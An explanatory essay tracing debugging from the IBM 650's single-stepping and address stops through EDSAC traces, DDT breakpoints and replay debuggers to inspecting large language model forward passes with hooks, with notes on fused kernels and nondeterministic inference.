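# Single-stepping and address stops, and whether a neural network's computation can be inspected the same way

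## What did single-stepping and address stops show a programmer?

Single-stepping means running a program one instruction, or one part of an instruction, at a time, with the machine halting after each. An address stop halts the machine when it reaches a memory address the operator has set at the console. Programmers of the 1950s and 1960s used both to find mistakes. They halted the machine partway through a calculation, read the numbers inside it off a panel of lights, and compared them with what they should have been. Software later took over most of this work. Instead of turning a switch, a programmer today sets a breakpoint, a place in a program where a debugging program takes control.

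Researchers now have a similar wish for large neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and much of present-day artificial intelligence. A neural network turns its input into an output through a very long series of additions and multiplications, using numbers that a training process, rather than a person, set beforehand. Researchers would like to halt a network partway and look inside to learn how it arrives at an answer and whether they can trust it. How much they could learn that way depends on what made halting and looking so productive on older machines. The IBM 650, sold from the mid-1950s, is a good machine to study because its manuals explain both its circuits and its users' habits.

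### The stored program and its cycle

IBM (1955) described the 650 as a "moderate-sized" machine for accounting, engineering, mathematics and research. Its memory was a metal drum that turned 12,500 times a minute. The larger version held 2,000 words, each made up of ten decimal digits and a sign, stored as patterns of magnetized spots. The machine found each word by its address, a four-digit number from 0000 to 1999 that identified the word's place on the drum.

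The 650 did arithmetic in registers, which were separate from the drum and held a few digits each, close to the circuits that worked on them. Sums, products and quotients built up in the accumulator, which had an upper and a lower half of ten digits each. The distributor held one word. Any number moving between the drum and the accumulator passed through it and stayed there until another replaced it. The program register held the current instruction, and two smaller registers, of two and four digits, held whichever part of that instruction the machine was acting on. The machine state is the contents of all these registers and the drum at one moment, roughly 20,000 decimal digits for the 650.

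The 650 was a stored-program computer, meaning that its instructions sat in the same memory as its data and in the same form. An instruction was a ten-digit word with three parts: two digits for the operation, four for the address of the data, and four for the address of the next instruction. IBM's *Customer Engineering Manual of Instruction* (1957), written for the people who maintained the machine, gives 15 1726 1972 as an example. Code 15 adds to the lower accumulator, the number to add is in location 1726, and the next instruction is in 1972. (Most later computers simply take the next instruction from the next address unless a branch intervenes.)

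The machine carried out each instruction in two half cycles. In the instruction (I) half cycle, it put the instruction's address into the four-digit address register, found that location on the drum and copied the word there into the program register. In the data (D) half cycle, it moved the operation code and data address from the program register into the two small registers, found the data, copied it into the distributor and started the operation. It then put the next instruction's address into the address register and began again. Conventional computers still use some version of this fetch-execute cycle.

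The 650's control circuits began searching for the next instruction before the accumulator had finished an addition. An interlock made them wait if they would need the arithmetic circuits before those were free. This overlap saved time without changing any result, so a programmer could still think of the machine as carrying out one instruction after another.

### Lights and switches

The operator's console was on the front of the machine. Its main display had ten columns of seven lights, one column per digit, and two more lights for the sign (da Cruz, 2001, *The IBM 650 Control Console*). The top two lights in a column stood for 0 and 5, and the five below them for 0 to 4. The reader added the two lit values, so 5 and 2 together meant 7. A lower bank of lights showed, in the same way, the operation code and the address in the two small registers. Another pair of lights showed whether that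 address belonged to an instruction or to data, and therefore which half cycle came next.

A programmer had to halt the machine to read any of this. In the University of Oklahoma textbook *Programming the IBM 650 Magnetic Drum Computer and Data Processing Machine*, Andree (1958) warned students that the lights changed so fast while a program ran that nearly all of them looked permanently lit.

The switches that mattered for this were the following:

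- The display switch selected what the ten-digit lights showed: either half of the accumulator, the distributor, the program register or a location on the drum.
- The storage-entry switches, one for each digit and one for the sign, let the operator set up a word by hand. They had an address of their own, 8000, so a program could also take an instruction from them.
- The four address-selection switches held an address.
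- The control switch had three positions, RUN, ADDRESS STOP and MANUAL.
- The half-cycle switch made the machine halt after every half cycle.

A programmer could read a register just by turning the display switch, without disturbing the calculation. Andree's directions for reading a word from the drum are to stop the program, set the address, turn the control switch to MANUAL and the display switch to its read-out position, then press three keys in order. The machine copied the word into the distributor to display it, overwriting what was there, and the reset key cleared the program register, so it made sense to read the registers before the drum.

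With the half-cycle switch on, each press of the program start key advanced the machine by half an instruction. According to IBM, the machine halted just after the next address had entered the address register and before acting on it. The lower lights therefore showed what the machine was about to do, while the accumulator and distributor held the result of the previous step.

For an address stop, a circuit compared the four address-selection switches with the address register. If all four digits matched and the control switch was set to ADDRESS STOP, a pulse turned off the "run latch", the circuit that allowed the machine to advance. Instruction and data addresses both passed through that register, and Andree confirms from the user's side that the computer stopped every time the program used the chosen address, whether to fetch an instruction or to find data. Pressing the start key resumed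 the program.

A programmer could also write a halt into the program. Operation code 01 stopped the machine if another console switch was set to STOP, and had no effect if the switch was set to RUN.

These facilities became standard equipment. IBM's *7150 Operator Console* (1960), a training manual for the console of the larger IBM 7070, lists address stop switches among the controls. For System/360, IBM's mid-1960s computer family, *360 50 Operating Procedures* (1966) includes "Instruction Stepping" among its routine procedures, and *Model 40 Operating Techniques* describes a start key that ran instructions in the manner set by a RATE switch. Other makers offered similar controls. *The Console*, a description of the controls of RCA's 301, lists one switch for halting after each stage of an instruction and another for halting after the whole instruction.

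### Stepping through a calculation

The 650 manual includes a short program that computes (A + B − C) × D / E. With A = 291, B = 9842, C = 133, D = 20 and E = 200, the answer is 1000. The programmer first wrote such a program on a planning chart. Each line gave one word's location, its digits and a remark on what the accumulator should hold after that step. In this program, the five numbers are in locations 0051 to 0055 and the seven instructions are in 0101 to 0107. The last column of the table is for a faulty version of the program.

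| Location | Instruction | Effect | Accumulator as planned | Accumulator with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 60 0051 0102 | Clear the accumulator, add A | 291 | 291 |
| 0102 | 10 0052 0103 | Add B | 10133 | 10133 |
| 0103 | 11 0053 0104 | Subtract C | 10000 | 291 |
| 0104 | 19 0054 0105 | Multiply by D | 200000 | 5820 |
| 0105 | 64 0055 0106 | Divide by E, discard the remainder | 1000 | 29 |
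| 0106 | 20 0027 0107 | Store the result in 0027 | 1000 | 29 |
| 0107 | 71 0027 8000 | Punch the result on a card | 1000 | 29 |

To step through the correct version, the programmer loads it, uses the address-selection switches and the transfer key to send the machine to location 0101, and turns on the half-cycle switch. The operation lights are blank and the address lights read 0101. The first press of the start key fetches the instruction, which changes the lights to 60 and 0051 but leaves the accumulator unchanged. The second press executes the instruction, and the upper accumulator then reads 291 and the address lights read 0102. The third press changes the lights to 10 and 0052, and the fourth leaves 10133 in the accumulator. After the sixth press, the accumulator reads 10000 and the machine is ready to fetch the multiplication from 0104.

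At this point the programmer has to turn the display switch to the lower half of the accumulator. The 650 multiplied by shifting the multiplier out of the upper half, digit by digit, while the product grew in the lower half. After the multiplication the upper half holds only zeros, and the 200000 is in the lower half, where the quotient 1000 will also appear. A programmer who left the switch on the upper half would see a row of zeros and might look for a fault that did not exist. To read the lights correctly, programmers had to know how each operation used the registers.

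### Finding a planted error

Andree recommended teaching debugging with "bug cards". The instructor punched one false instruction on a card and put it at the end of the program deck, so that it loaded over the correct instruction, and the student had to find the error. Suppose a bug card changes location 0103 from 11 0053 0104 to 11 0052 0104. This one-digit change makes the machine subtract B, which it has just added.

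The faulty instruction is valid, so no warning light comes on. The accumulator goes back to 291, the multiplication gives 5820, and the division gives 29 with a remainder of 20, which code 64 throws away. The machine punches 29 on a card. From the card alone, the programmer can tell that the answer is wrong but not much more, since a mispunched number or a mistake in any of five arithmetic instructions could also produce a wrong answer.

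Stepping narrows this down quickly. Everything agrees with the chart through the fourth press. At the fifth, the lights read 11 and 0052 where the chart has 11 and 0053, and a programmer who notices this catches the mistake before the subtraction happens. Otherwise, the mistake is visible at the sixth press, when the accumulator reads 291 instead of 10000. The accumulator held the right value two presses earlier and only one instruction has run since, so either that instruction or the number it used is wrong. The distributor helps to separate the two cases because it still holds the number used in an addition or subtraction afterwards. Here it holds 9842, which is B instead of the C on the chart.

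An address stop gets to the same place with less work. The programmer sends the machine to 0101 as before, then resets the address-selection switches to 0104, turns the control switch to ADDRESS STOP and presses start once. The machine runs three instructions at full speed and halts with 0104 in the address register. It has not yet fetched the multiplication, so the registers still hold what the subtraction left. By turning the display switch, the programmer can read the wrong result, 291, in the upper accumulator, the wrong operand, 9842, in the distributor, and the wrong instruction, 11 0052 0104, in the program register.

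Because the stop also responds to data addresses, the programmer could have set it to 0053, the home of C. The correct program halts there when it goes to read C. The faulty program never halts at all and runs on to punch its card, which by itself proves that nothing in the calculation uses C. (The programmer has to set this stop after loading, since the loading routine passes the same addresses through the same register as it fills the drum.)

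An address stop saves five key presses over seven instructions, and many more in a longer program. Andree put the 650's usual pace at more than 60,000 steps a minute, so a fault ten seconds into a run comes after about 10,000 instructions. Reaching it by half cycles would take about 20,000 presses, while a machine running to an address stop gets there in ten seconds. If the accumulator is wrong at the stop, the fault has already happened; otherwise it comes later in the run. A few well-chosen stops bring the programmer close enough to step through the remaining instructions one at a time.

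Andree also recommended the address stop for programs stuck in a loop. In one of his examples, a single wrong instruction address near the end of a short program keeps sending the machine back to an earlier step, so it never reaches the instruction that punches the answer. A stop set on the punching instruction would never take effect, while one set inside the loop would halt the machine on every pass.

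The address stop held one address at a time and compared only addresses, so it could not halt the machine when the accumulator reached 291, or wait until the three-hundredth pass through a loop. A programmer who wanted that had to build the test into the program, with a branch instruction leading to a code 01 halt. Even so, a photo caption in computer-history.info's *IBM 650 Computer* calls working at the console "a remarkably efficient way to debug a program", though machine time was expensive enough that programmers soon looked for other ways.

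### Five conditions behind the method

A row of lights reading 291 exposed the fault only because of five facts about the machine and how people worked with it.

Only one instruction ran at a time, so when a wrong value appeared between two halts half a cycle apart, the programmer had a single instruction to examine. The 650 was a slight exception because it fetched ahead and read the next card while it calculated, but interlocks and separate storage for incoming cards kept this overlap from affecting the results.

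**Each instruction changed only a small part of the machine's state.** An addition changed the accumulator and the distributor but none of the 2,000 words on the drum. A store instruction changed one of those words, and reading a card changed ten. The state held about 20,000 digits, but the programmer usually had to compare only two or three numbers from one halt to the next, and could do it by eye.

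The programmer assigned each location its meaning. Location 0053 held C because the planning chart put C there, and nothing in the stored word identified it as C. An instruction and a quantity were both ten digits long, and either could be stored anywhere on the drum. Andree told students always to have the flow chart and the program listing on the console shelf before they sat down to debug, because the lights showed only digits. Location was a less reliable guide to meaning in programs that reused a location or rewrote their own instructions, as one of the manual's loading routines does. For those programs, the programmer had to know when the machine had halted as well as where.

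**A run could be repeated exactly.** The same cards and the same starting point gave the same numbers at every halt, so a programmer who had gone past the fault could start again and stop earlier. But the drum kept its contents even with the power off, and a program that reached anything an earlier user had left there would behave unpredictably, so Andree advised clearing the drum or filling it with halt instructions before loading. The 650 also checked the coding of the digits in its main registers and halted with a warning light if one was invalid, so an electrical failure was unlikely to be mistaken for a programming error.

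**The programmer had an expected value to compare with.** The chart had 10000 for the third step because someone had worked out the sum beforehand. Andree's rule for complex programs was to debug with data whose answer is known, working it out on a desk calculator with one- or two-digit numbers if necessary. Following this rule requires knowing what the program should do at each step. Without the chart, the programmer halted at 0104 would have had a clear, repeatable reading of 291 but no reason to think it was wrong.

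## Why did programmers move from the console to breakpoints, dumps and traces?

Stepping through a program at the console kept the whole computer waiting while one person read the lights and thought. Halbert (1978), in *A LISP Debugger for Display Terminals*, attributes the move away from the console to expense. Programmers had operated the early machines themselves and debugged at the console, but the machines were too expensive to tie up for so long, so programmers took printouts away to study. They returned to debugging live programs only when computers became cheaper or could serve several people at once.

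Programmers moved away from the console at different times in different places. The group that ran EDSAC, a computer that began work at Cambridge University in 1949, was developing alternatives before IBM put the 650 on sale.

### Letting the program run and printing a record

The first programmers did not expect debugging to be much of a problem. Campbell-Kelly (1990), in *The Airy Tape*, found evidence of this in a paper tape of an undebugged EDSAC program from 1949, probably the first substantial application anyone wrote for a stored-program computer. Maurice Wilkes, who led the project, recalled realizing in June of that year, as he walked between the EDSAC room and the tape punches, that "a good part of the remainder of my life" would go into finding his own errors (memoir quoted in Cox, 2008, *The Discovery of Debugging*). Stanley Gill, who began research at Cambridge that autumn, in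 1951 published a paper on diagnosing mistakes, and his 1952 doctoral thesis had a chapter on the same subject, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives.

In *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, a textbook they revised in 1957, Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill called stepping through a program while watching the displays "a very slow and inefficient process". It was worst on a machine that showed numbers in binary, as EDSAC did. They preferred to let the machine run without interruption and print a record for the programmer to study later.

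The simplest record was a post-mortem, a printout of part of the memory that later programmers called a memory dump. Once the program had stopped, the operator read in a short extra program to print it. Some versions printed the words as numbers and others as instructions, and the programmer had to know which to ask for. A comparison post-mortem read the original program tape a second time and printed only the words that had changed during the run, which saved paper and a lot of reading.

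A post-mortem shows only the state at the end of a run, which may be long after the mistake. The Cambridge group wrote checking routines to follow the course of a run. One type, the check-point subroutine, planted jump instructions at places the programmer specified. When the program reached one, it jumped to the subroutine, which printed a symbol to mark how far the run had got or printed the contents of chosen locations, then returned control to the program.

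Another type took the program's instructions one at a time, carried each one out, and printed the letter that stood for its operation, starting a new line at every jump. The programmer could read this printout, called a trace, to find the exact point where the machine had left the intended sequence. A shorter form listed only the jumps and condensed the loops. In Wilkes and colleagues' example, "67 – 53(100)" means that the program jumped from location 67 back to location 53 a hundred times.

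Tracing is in effect single-stepping done by a program, which prints the results. It slowed the calculation considerably, and if the mistake came late in a run, the machine wasted a lot of time printing steps that had gone well. The group found ways to reduce this waste. A tracing routine could stay silent until the program had passed a given location a given number of times, or let subroutines run untraced at full speed. It could also keep the trace in a small area of memory, overwriting the oldest entries, so that after a stop the programmer could print just the last twenty jumps. Wilkes and colleagues reported that tracing was less widely useful than they had expected, though they thought it hard to beat for short programs with intricate branching. They also noticed that programmers favored whatever was simplest to use, and that it mattered whether an operator working under pressure could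 find the right tape.

### How a breakpoint works

EDSAC had a "break-point order", an instruction that stopped the machine if a key on the control desk was down and otherwise did nothing. The programmer had to write it into the program beforehand, as with the 650's code 01. The later kind of breakpoint can go almost anywhere in a program already in memory, and the user sets it by typing an address.

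Much of the work on typewriter debugging took place at MIT. Bitsavers, an online archive of computer manuals, lists a memo dated 25 July 1960 on FLIT ("Flexowriter Interrogation Tape"), a debugger for the TX-0, an early transistor computer. A Flexowriter was an electric typewriter that could also read and punch paper tape. FLIT's successor, for the Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) PDP-1 computer, was DDT ("DEC Debugging Tape").

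The mechanism is easiest to follow in a manual for a simpler program of the same kind. Rothman (1967), in *Octal Debugging Program*, describes a debugger for DEC's small PDP-8 that took up 384 words of memory and accepted one-letter commands from a Teletype. Suppose the user wants to stop at location 0300:

1. The user types B 0300. The debugger copies the instruction at 0300 into a table, along with its address, and writes a jump to itself in the instruction's place.
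2. The user starts the program. It runs at full speed until it reaches 0300, where the machine carries out the planted jump.
3. The jump leaves a record of where it came from, so the debugger can find the breakpoint in its table. The debugger saves the contents of the accumulator and of the link, a one-bit register beside it, before its own work can overwrite them.
4. The user reads the saved registers or any memory location, and can change them.
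5. The user types C, for "continue". The debugger puts the original instruction back, restores the registers and jumps to 0300, so the program carries on with the instruction it was about to execute.

This debugger could hold seven breakpoints at once, while the 650's console could hold only one address. But each breakpoint worked only once, because the debugger removed its jump instruction when the program continued. In the proceedings of DEC's user society, DECUS (1964), Michael Wolfberg explained how DDT kept a breakpoint set after the program continued. When the programmer gave the command to proceed, DDT executed the instruction that the jump had replaced, then resumed the program at the next one. The programmer could also type a number before the command to make DDT ignore that many further passes, and so could now stop on the three-hundredth pass through a loop without adding anything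 to the program.

The substitution could cause a fault when the replaced instruction was a subroutine call. A call records the address to return to, and when DDT carried out the saved call, that address lay inside DDT. If the user then moved the breakpoint into the subroutine and the program stopped there, the eventual return went wrong. Wolfberg's own debugger, ID, handled breakpoints differently and avoided the fault.

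The 650's address stop could halt a program when it used a chosen location for data. A breakpoint could not, because the planted jump takes effect only when the machine tries to execute it. Halbert noted that few machines had the hardware to stop on access to data. To stop when memory reached a particular state, a debugger had to simulate the program or step through it, checking the condition as it went, which was slow, as tracing had been.

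### From lights to the programmer's own symbols

Time-sharing removed the original objection to sitting and thinking, because the computer switched rapidly among several users and could serve the others while one paused. It also took the console away from users. Wolfberg wrote in DECUS that, with some of the indicator lights no longer available, breakpoints became one of the most efficient ways to debug. His debugger, ID, stayed on a magnetic drum while the user's program ran, so a faulty program could not damage it. DDT, by contrast, sat in the same memory as the program and took up a quarter of the PDP-1's 4,096 words. Users could also save a copy of a program on the drum and later restart from that state without reading in a tape.

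In *Interactive machine-language programming*, written at Berkeley in the mid-1960s, Lampson argued that an interactive debugger should work differently from one that prints results for later study. A person at a terminal cannot use large volumes of output, so "dumps and traces are to be avoided at all costs". The user should be able to examine and alter selected locations instead of printing a dump, and set breakpoints instead of running a trace. Both the user and the debugger should use the programmer's own symbols rather than octal digits where convenient.

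The symbols came from the assembler, the program that turns written instructions into machine code. It keeps a table matching each name in the program to a number. To display a word from memory, Lampson's system looked up the operation part in this table, then found the name with the largest address that did not exceed the address in the word, and appended the difference. The result might read "LDA I NUTS + 2", an instruction to load the accumulator through the location two places after NUTS. Lampson wanted this output to match what the programmer had written, and estimated that a good assembler and such a debugger together could cut the time to write and debug a program by a factor of perhaps five.

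His breakpoints could also be selective, because the user could attach a short routine that ran at every break and printed something only if a condition held. He kept a command for stepping one instruction at a time but deliberately left out a fully automatic trace.

Names made the display easier to read, but DDT could still use the table to show a word as an instruction when the programmer had meant it as a number. In DECUS, D. J. Edwards and Marvin Minsky proposed keeping more information from the time of input so that DDT could suppress "meaningless symbolic interpretations of data quantities". Programmers on the 650 had looked at the planning chart to tell whether a word was an instruction or a number.

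High-level languages such as FORTRAN and LISP widened the gap between what people wrote and what the machine held. According to Halbert, their users wanted to see the language's abstract machine, with its variables and statements, rather than the real one underneath. Compiling a program normally discards the variable names and the boundaries between statements, so the compiler had to save them for the debugger. Debuggers then stepped through a program by statement or expression, each of which might stand for many machine instructions.

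Lampson considered a program of 10,000 instructions large. Nobody could check every register after every step of such a program. As programs grew, programmers inspected a smaller share of the machine's state and relied more on software to label what they saw with names.

### Knowing where to look

A programmer with no idea where the fault lies has little basis for choosing where to set a breakpoint. Scowen (1972), in *Debugging Computer Programs*, a survey from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote that the basic handicap of "active" debugging aids, those the programmer directs after noticing an error, is that they "rely on foreknowledge of where the errors will occur". Narrowing down the fault with successive stops, as on the 650, helps only a programmer who knows what the values should be at each stop.

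Scowen thought "passive" aids, which work without any effort from the programmer, were generally more useful. Examples are error messages and automatic post-mortems. He particularly valued the retroactive trace, a printout of the route a program took just before it failed. Nobody has to choose a place in advance, and in an endless loop the trace can show the whole loop instead of only the point where the machine stopped. When a program crashes, this is an advantage over Lampson's scheme. The trace helps less when a program runs to the end and prints a wrong answer. In Scowen's example, a programmer types 997 for 977, but the program is still legal, so no failure triggers the trace.

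A recording of the entire run lets the programmer start from the wrong answer and work backwards. Balzer (1969), in *EXDAMS*, described such a system at the RAND Corporation. EXDAMS analyzed the user's program and inserted statements that wrote each new value and each choice of branch to a history tape as the program ran. The user then watched the recorded run on a screen, forwards or backwards and at any speed. An ordinary program cannot run backwards because each assignment overwrites the previous value, but the tape kept the old values.

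Balzer called the most ambitious display "flowback analysis". The user picked a value, and EXDAMS showed the statement that had produced it, the values that statement had used, and the statements that had produced those. In his example, A = B + C − 10 gives 105, with B equal to 8 and C to 107. The level above shows that B came from R − 1 and C from A + E. A user who thinks 107 looks wrong follows C's branch up another level. The same procedure would lead from the 650's wrong answer of 29 back to the subtraction that used B. Users can trace an error this way without guessing beforehand where to stop the program, as long as they recognize which values are wrong.

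This recording and replaying needed a lot of input and output, and Balzer acknowledged that he had sacrificed efficiency. He had no performance figures because he was still debugging EXDAMS when he wrote the report.

A quarter of a century later, Lieberman and Fry (1995), in *Bridging the Gulf Between Code and Behavior in Programming*, made the same complaint as Scowen. Traces and breakpoints, they wrote, require "some plausible hypothesis as to where the bug might be". In theory, a programmer can avoid this problem by single-stepping until the error appears, but in practice there are far too many steps. A typical stepper pauses before each expression, and the programmer must choose whether to see the details inside it or skip over them before knowing whether the expression is relevant to the bug.

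Their program, ZStep 94, kept a complete history as it stepped through LISP code. A programmer who skipped an expression and later saw that its result was wrong could step back into it. Clicking on a shape the code had drawn took the stepper to the moment that shape appeared, so a programmer could start from a visible mistake instead of guessing where to look.

ZStep was a prototype for a subset of LISP, and Lieberman and Fry did no formal user testing. They conceded that full histories need enormous amounts of storage, that the method might not suit bugs that appear only after long runs, and that it could not correctly reverse complex changes to shared data. They expected most bugs to be shallow enough that these limits would not matter. For larger programs, they suggested running at normal speed until an error occurred, finding out which functions were active, and then rerunning the program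 from the beginning with history kept only for those functions.

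## What counts as a step in a large model, and can the model be stopped there?

A large language model is a program running on digital hardware, so an engineer with access to it can halt it, read its numbers and let it continue. Where to halt it is less obvious than it was on the 650, whose designers had set the stopping points with a half-cycle switch. A step in a model can be as small as one multiplication or as large as one word of output, which may take hundreds of billions of multiplications.

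### The forward pass in order

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. They read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produce one new token per forward pass. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the pass in the order of its computation:

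1. The program looks up each token of the text in a table of weights and copies out its row, a list of several thousand numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.
2. In the attention block, the program brings in information from earlier tokens. Each of many attention heads computes a list called a query from the residual stream at the current position, and a key from the stream at this position and every earlier one. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The head uses these shares to mix further lists computed from the same positions, the values. The program adds the heads' results to the residual stream.
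3. In the feed-forward block, the program works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, applies a fixed curve to every number in that list, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and again adds the result to the stream.
4. Steps 2 and 3 make up one layer. The program repeats them in the next layer with different weights, and so on through the stack.
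5. After the last layer, it multiplies the residual stream at the last position by one more matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
6. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and starts the next pass.

If x is the residual stream entering a layer at one position, the layer performs two additions. It computes m = x + attention(x and the earlier positions), then y = m + feed-forward(m), and y enters the next layer. The program also rescales the numbers going into each block to keep them in a steady range. Most programs save the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so each pass after the first has to process only the newest token.

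### Four sizes of step

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its 405 billion weights. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 810 billion operations. At one operation per second, stepping through the first token would take about 25,700 years. But the model has only 126 layers, so stepping through it at one layer per second would take about two minutes.

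Newer models have more weights but use a smaller share of them at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights and calls it the largest open-weight release as of July 2026.

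| Steps needed for one new token | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications and additions | 810 billion | 98 billion | 208 billion |
| Time at one operation a second | 25,700 years | 3,100 years | 6,600 years |
| Layers | 126 | 61 | 93 |
| Forward passes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One matrix multiplication is a step of intermediate size. Each layer of Llama has nine: four that produce the queries, keys, values and the attention block's output, two that multiply the queries by the keys and the attention weights by the values, and three in the feed-forward block. Across all layers, plus the final multiplication that produces the logits, this makes 1,135 per token. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token passes through seven experts per layer with three matrices each, so the experts alone account for 1,281 multiplications.

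The operation counts are rough. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), which compares designs by their multiply-and-add operations per token, counts the matrix multiplications but leaves out the rescaling, the softmax and the selection of experts. It also counts the work attention does to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, which the rule of two operations per weight misses. For a text of T tokens and a residual stream of width d, this work takes 2Td multiply-adds in every layer. In Llama, where d is 16,384, it is about 1% of the work on the weights after 1,000 tokens and as large as that work after 100,000. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both use forms of attention that need less computation for long texts.

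A single multiplication is too small a step to be useful, because it contributes only one term to a sum of thousands. A layer is a more natural step, because the program finishes one layer before it starts the next, and everything the layer has done at a position is in the residual stream. But a layer changes far more than an instruction on the 650 did. A layer of Llama adds something to all 16,384 numbers at every position it processes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps a residual stream of 28,672 numbers per token, four times as wide as the 7,168 numbers its blocks work on. The 650's entire state was about 20,000 digits. Someone stepping through a model by layers would make few stops, but would find too many changes at each stop to compare by eye.

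A complete record of the model's state has to include both the residual stream and the KV cache, because later tokens will use the cache. In Kimi K3, layers read the residual streams of earlier layers as well as the latest one, so a record made after layer 50 would also have to keep the earlier streams.

### A nearly fixed route

A program on the 650 could branch, so a programmer could use an address stop to learn whether it reached a given location. A transformer without experts performs the same matrix multiplications in the same order for every token, whatever the text. Every pass reaches every layer, so an engineer who stops the model at layer 40 learns nothing from the fact that the stop took effect, only from the numbers at that point.

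Expert routing brings back a kind of branch. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that a small matrix called the router turns the residual stream into one score per expert, and the program runs only the experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs six of 384 in each layer, plus one expert that every token uses, which allows about 4.3 trillion selections per layer. The selection depends only on which token it is in the first three layers, but in later layers it depends on the numbers computed so far. Some of the model's attention blocks similarly select up to 1,024 compressed records of earlier tokens. An engineer could log all these selections and get something like the lists of jumps that EDSAC's tracing routines printed.

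Routing also makes two runs harder to compare. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that if two inputs go to different experts, the numbers inside a feed-forward block in one run have no counterparts in the other. The block's total output can still be compared because the program adds it to the residual stream the same way in both runs.

The other main exception to the fixed route is the choice of token. If the program draws at random, two runs of the same prompt can pick different tokens, and every later pass starts from a different text. The model ends an answer by producing a special token, so these choices also determine the number of passes.

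### Halting a model with a hook

Most researchers run models in PyTorch, a Python library in which each layer and block is a named object. The user can attach a function, called a hook, to any of these objects. Each time the object produces its output, PyTorch calls the hook with that output and continues only after the hook returns. The hook can copy the numbers, print a summary of them, or return different numbers for the rest of the pass to use.

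A hook does the same job as the jump that the PDP-8 debugger inserted into a program, but the user doesn't have to overwrite anything, because PyTorch checks for hooks each time it runs a layer. To halt the model, the user puts a Python breakpoint inside the hook. The program then stops there, with the layer's output in memory, until the user resumes it.

Several libraries make this easier. *Transformer Lens* describes one that loads an open-weight model and lets the user store any internal activation or attach functions that edit activations during the run. *Comgra* (Dietz, Fellenz and colleagues, 2024) lists NNsight and Pyvene as other tools for inspecting models and intervening in them. The paper's own tool, also called Comgra, records activations and shows them in a browser, with a diagram of which values depend on which.

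Researchers usually copy a model's activations and study them after the run, as the Cambridge group did with its printouts, rather than inspect a halted model. In Llama, storing the residual stream after every layer takes about 4 megabytes per token at two bytes a number, or about 4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt, not counting anything inside the blocks. Dietz and colleagues write that there are too many ways to look at a network to record them all, so the user has to choose in advance. Anyone who forgets to record a value has to rerun the model, and may have to repeat the training to see how that value developed. Scowen made the same complaint about debugging aids in 1972, although rerunning a trained model on one prompt takes only seconds.

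All of this requires the weights. The companies with the strongest models keep their weights private, so outsiders who use these models over the internet cannot attach hooks.

### Values that the program never stores

Hooks go between the parts of a program, so a program built for speed, which has fewer parts, has fewer places to put them. Large models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. A piece of code that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. Moving numbers between the cores and the GPU's main memory can take longer than the arithmetic, so engineers fuse several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results inside the cores and writes only the final result to main memory.

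Attention shows how much memory a model can save by not storing intermediate values. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the weights that a single head gives to earlier tokens would fill a table with about 5 billion entries, and Llama has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps a running total, without ever storing the full table. DeepSeek's engineers replaced most of the hundreds of separate operations in V4 with fused kernels. In training, they also discard most of the values that pass between layers and recompute them when needed.

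To see the attention shares, a researcher has to run a slower version of the program that computes and stores them separately. This version does the same mathematics but may add the numbers in a different order, which changes the results slightly.

### Why a second run can differ

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

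Thinking Machines traced the variation in results to the size of the batch. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels divide up their sums differently depending on how many requests there are. With only a few, for example, a kernel may split one long sum among several cores so that none sits idle. The numbers behind one user's answer therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time. But the usual kernels for a forward pass don't add numbers in order of arrival, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

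Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The program always took the most probable token, so every answer should have been the same. Instead, there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A rounding difference had changed which of two almost equally probable tokens ranked first, and the model then continued from a different text.

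The remedy is to make every kernel add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when attention has to sum over 1,000 stored tokens, the kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of dividing them evenly among however many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels were also slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

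Two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes by comparing complete sets of logits bit by bit. They varied the batch size, how the server split up the prompt, and whether it reused stored keys and values. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every type.

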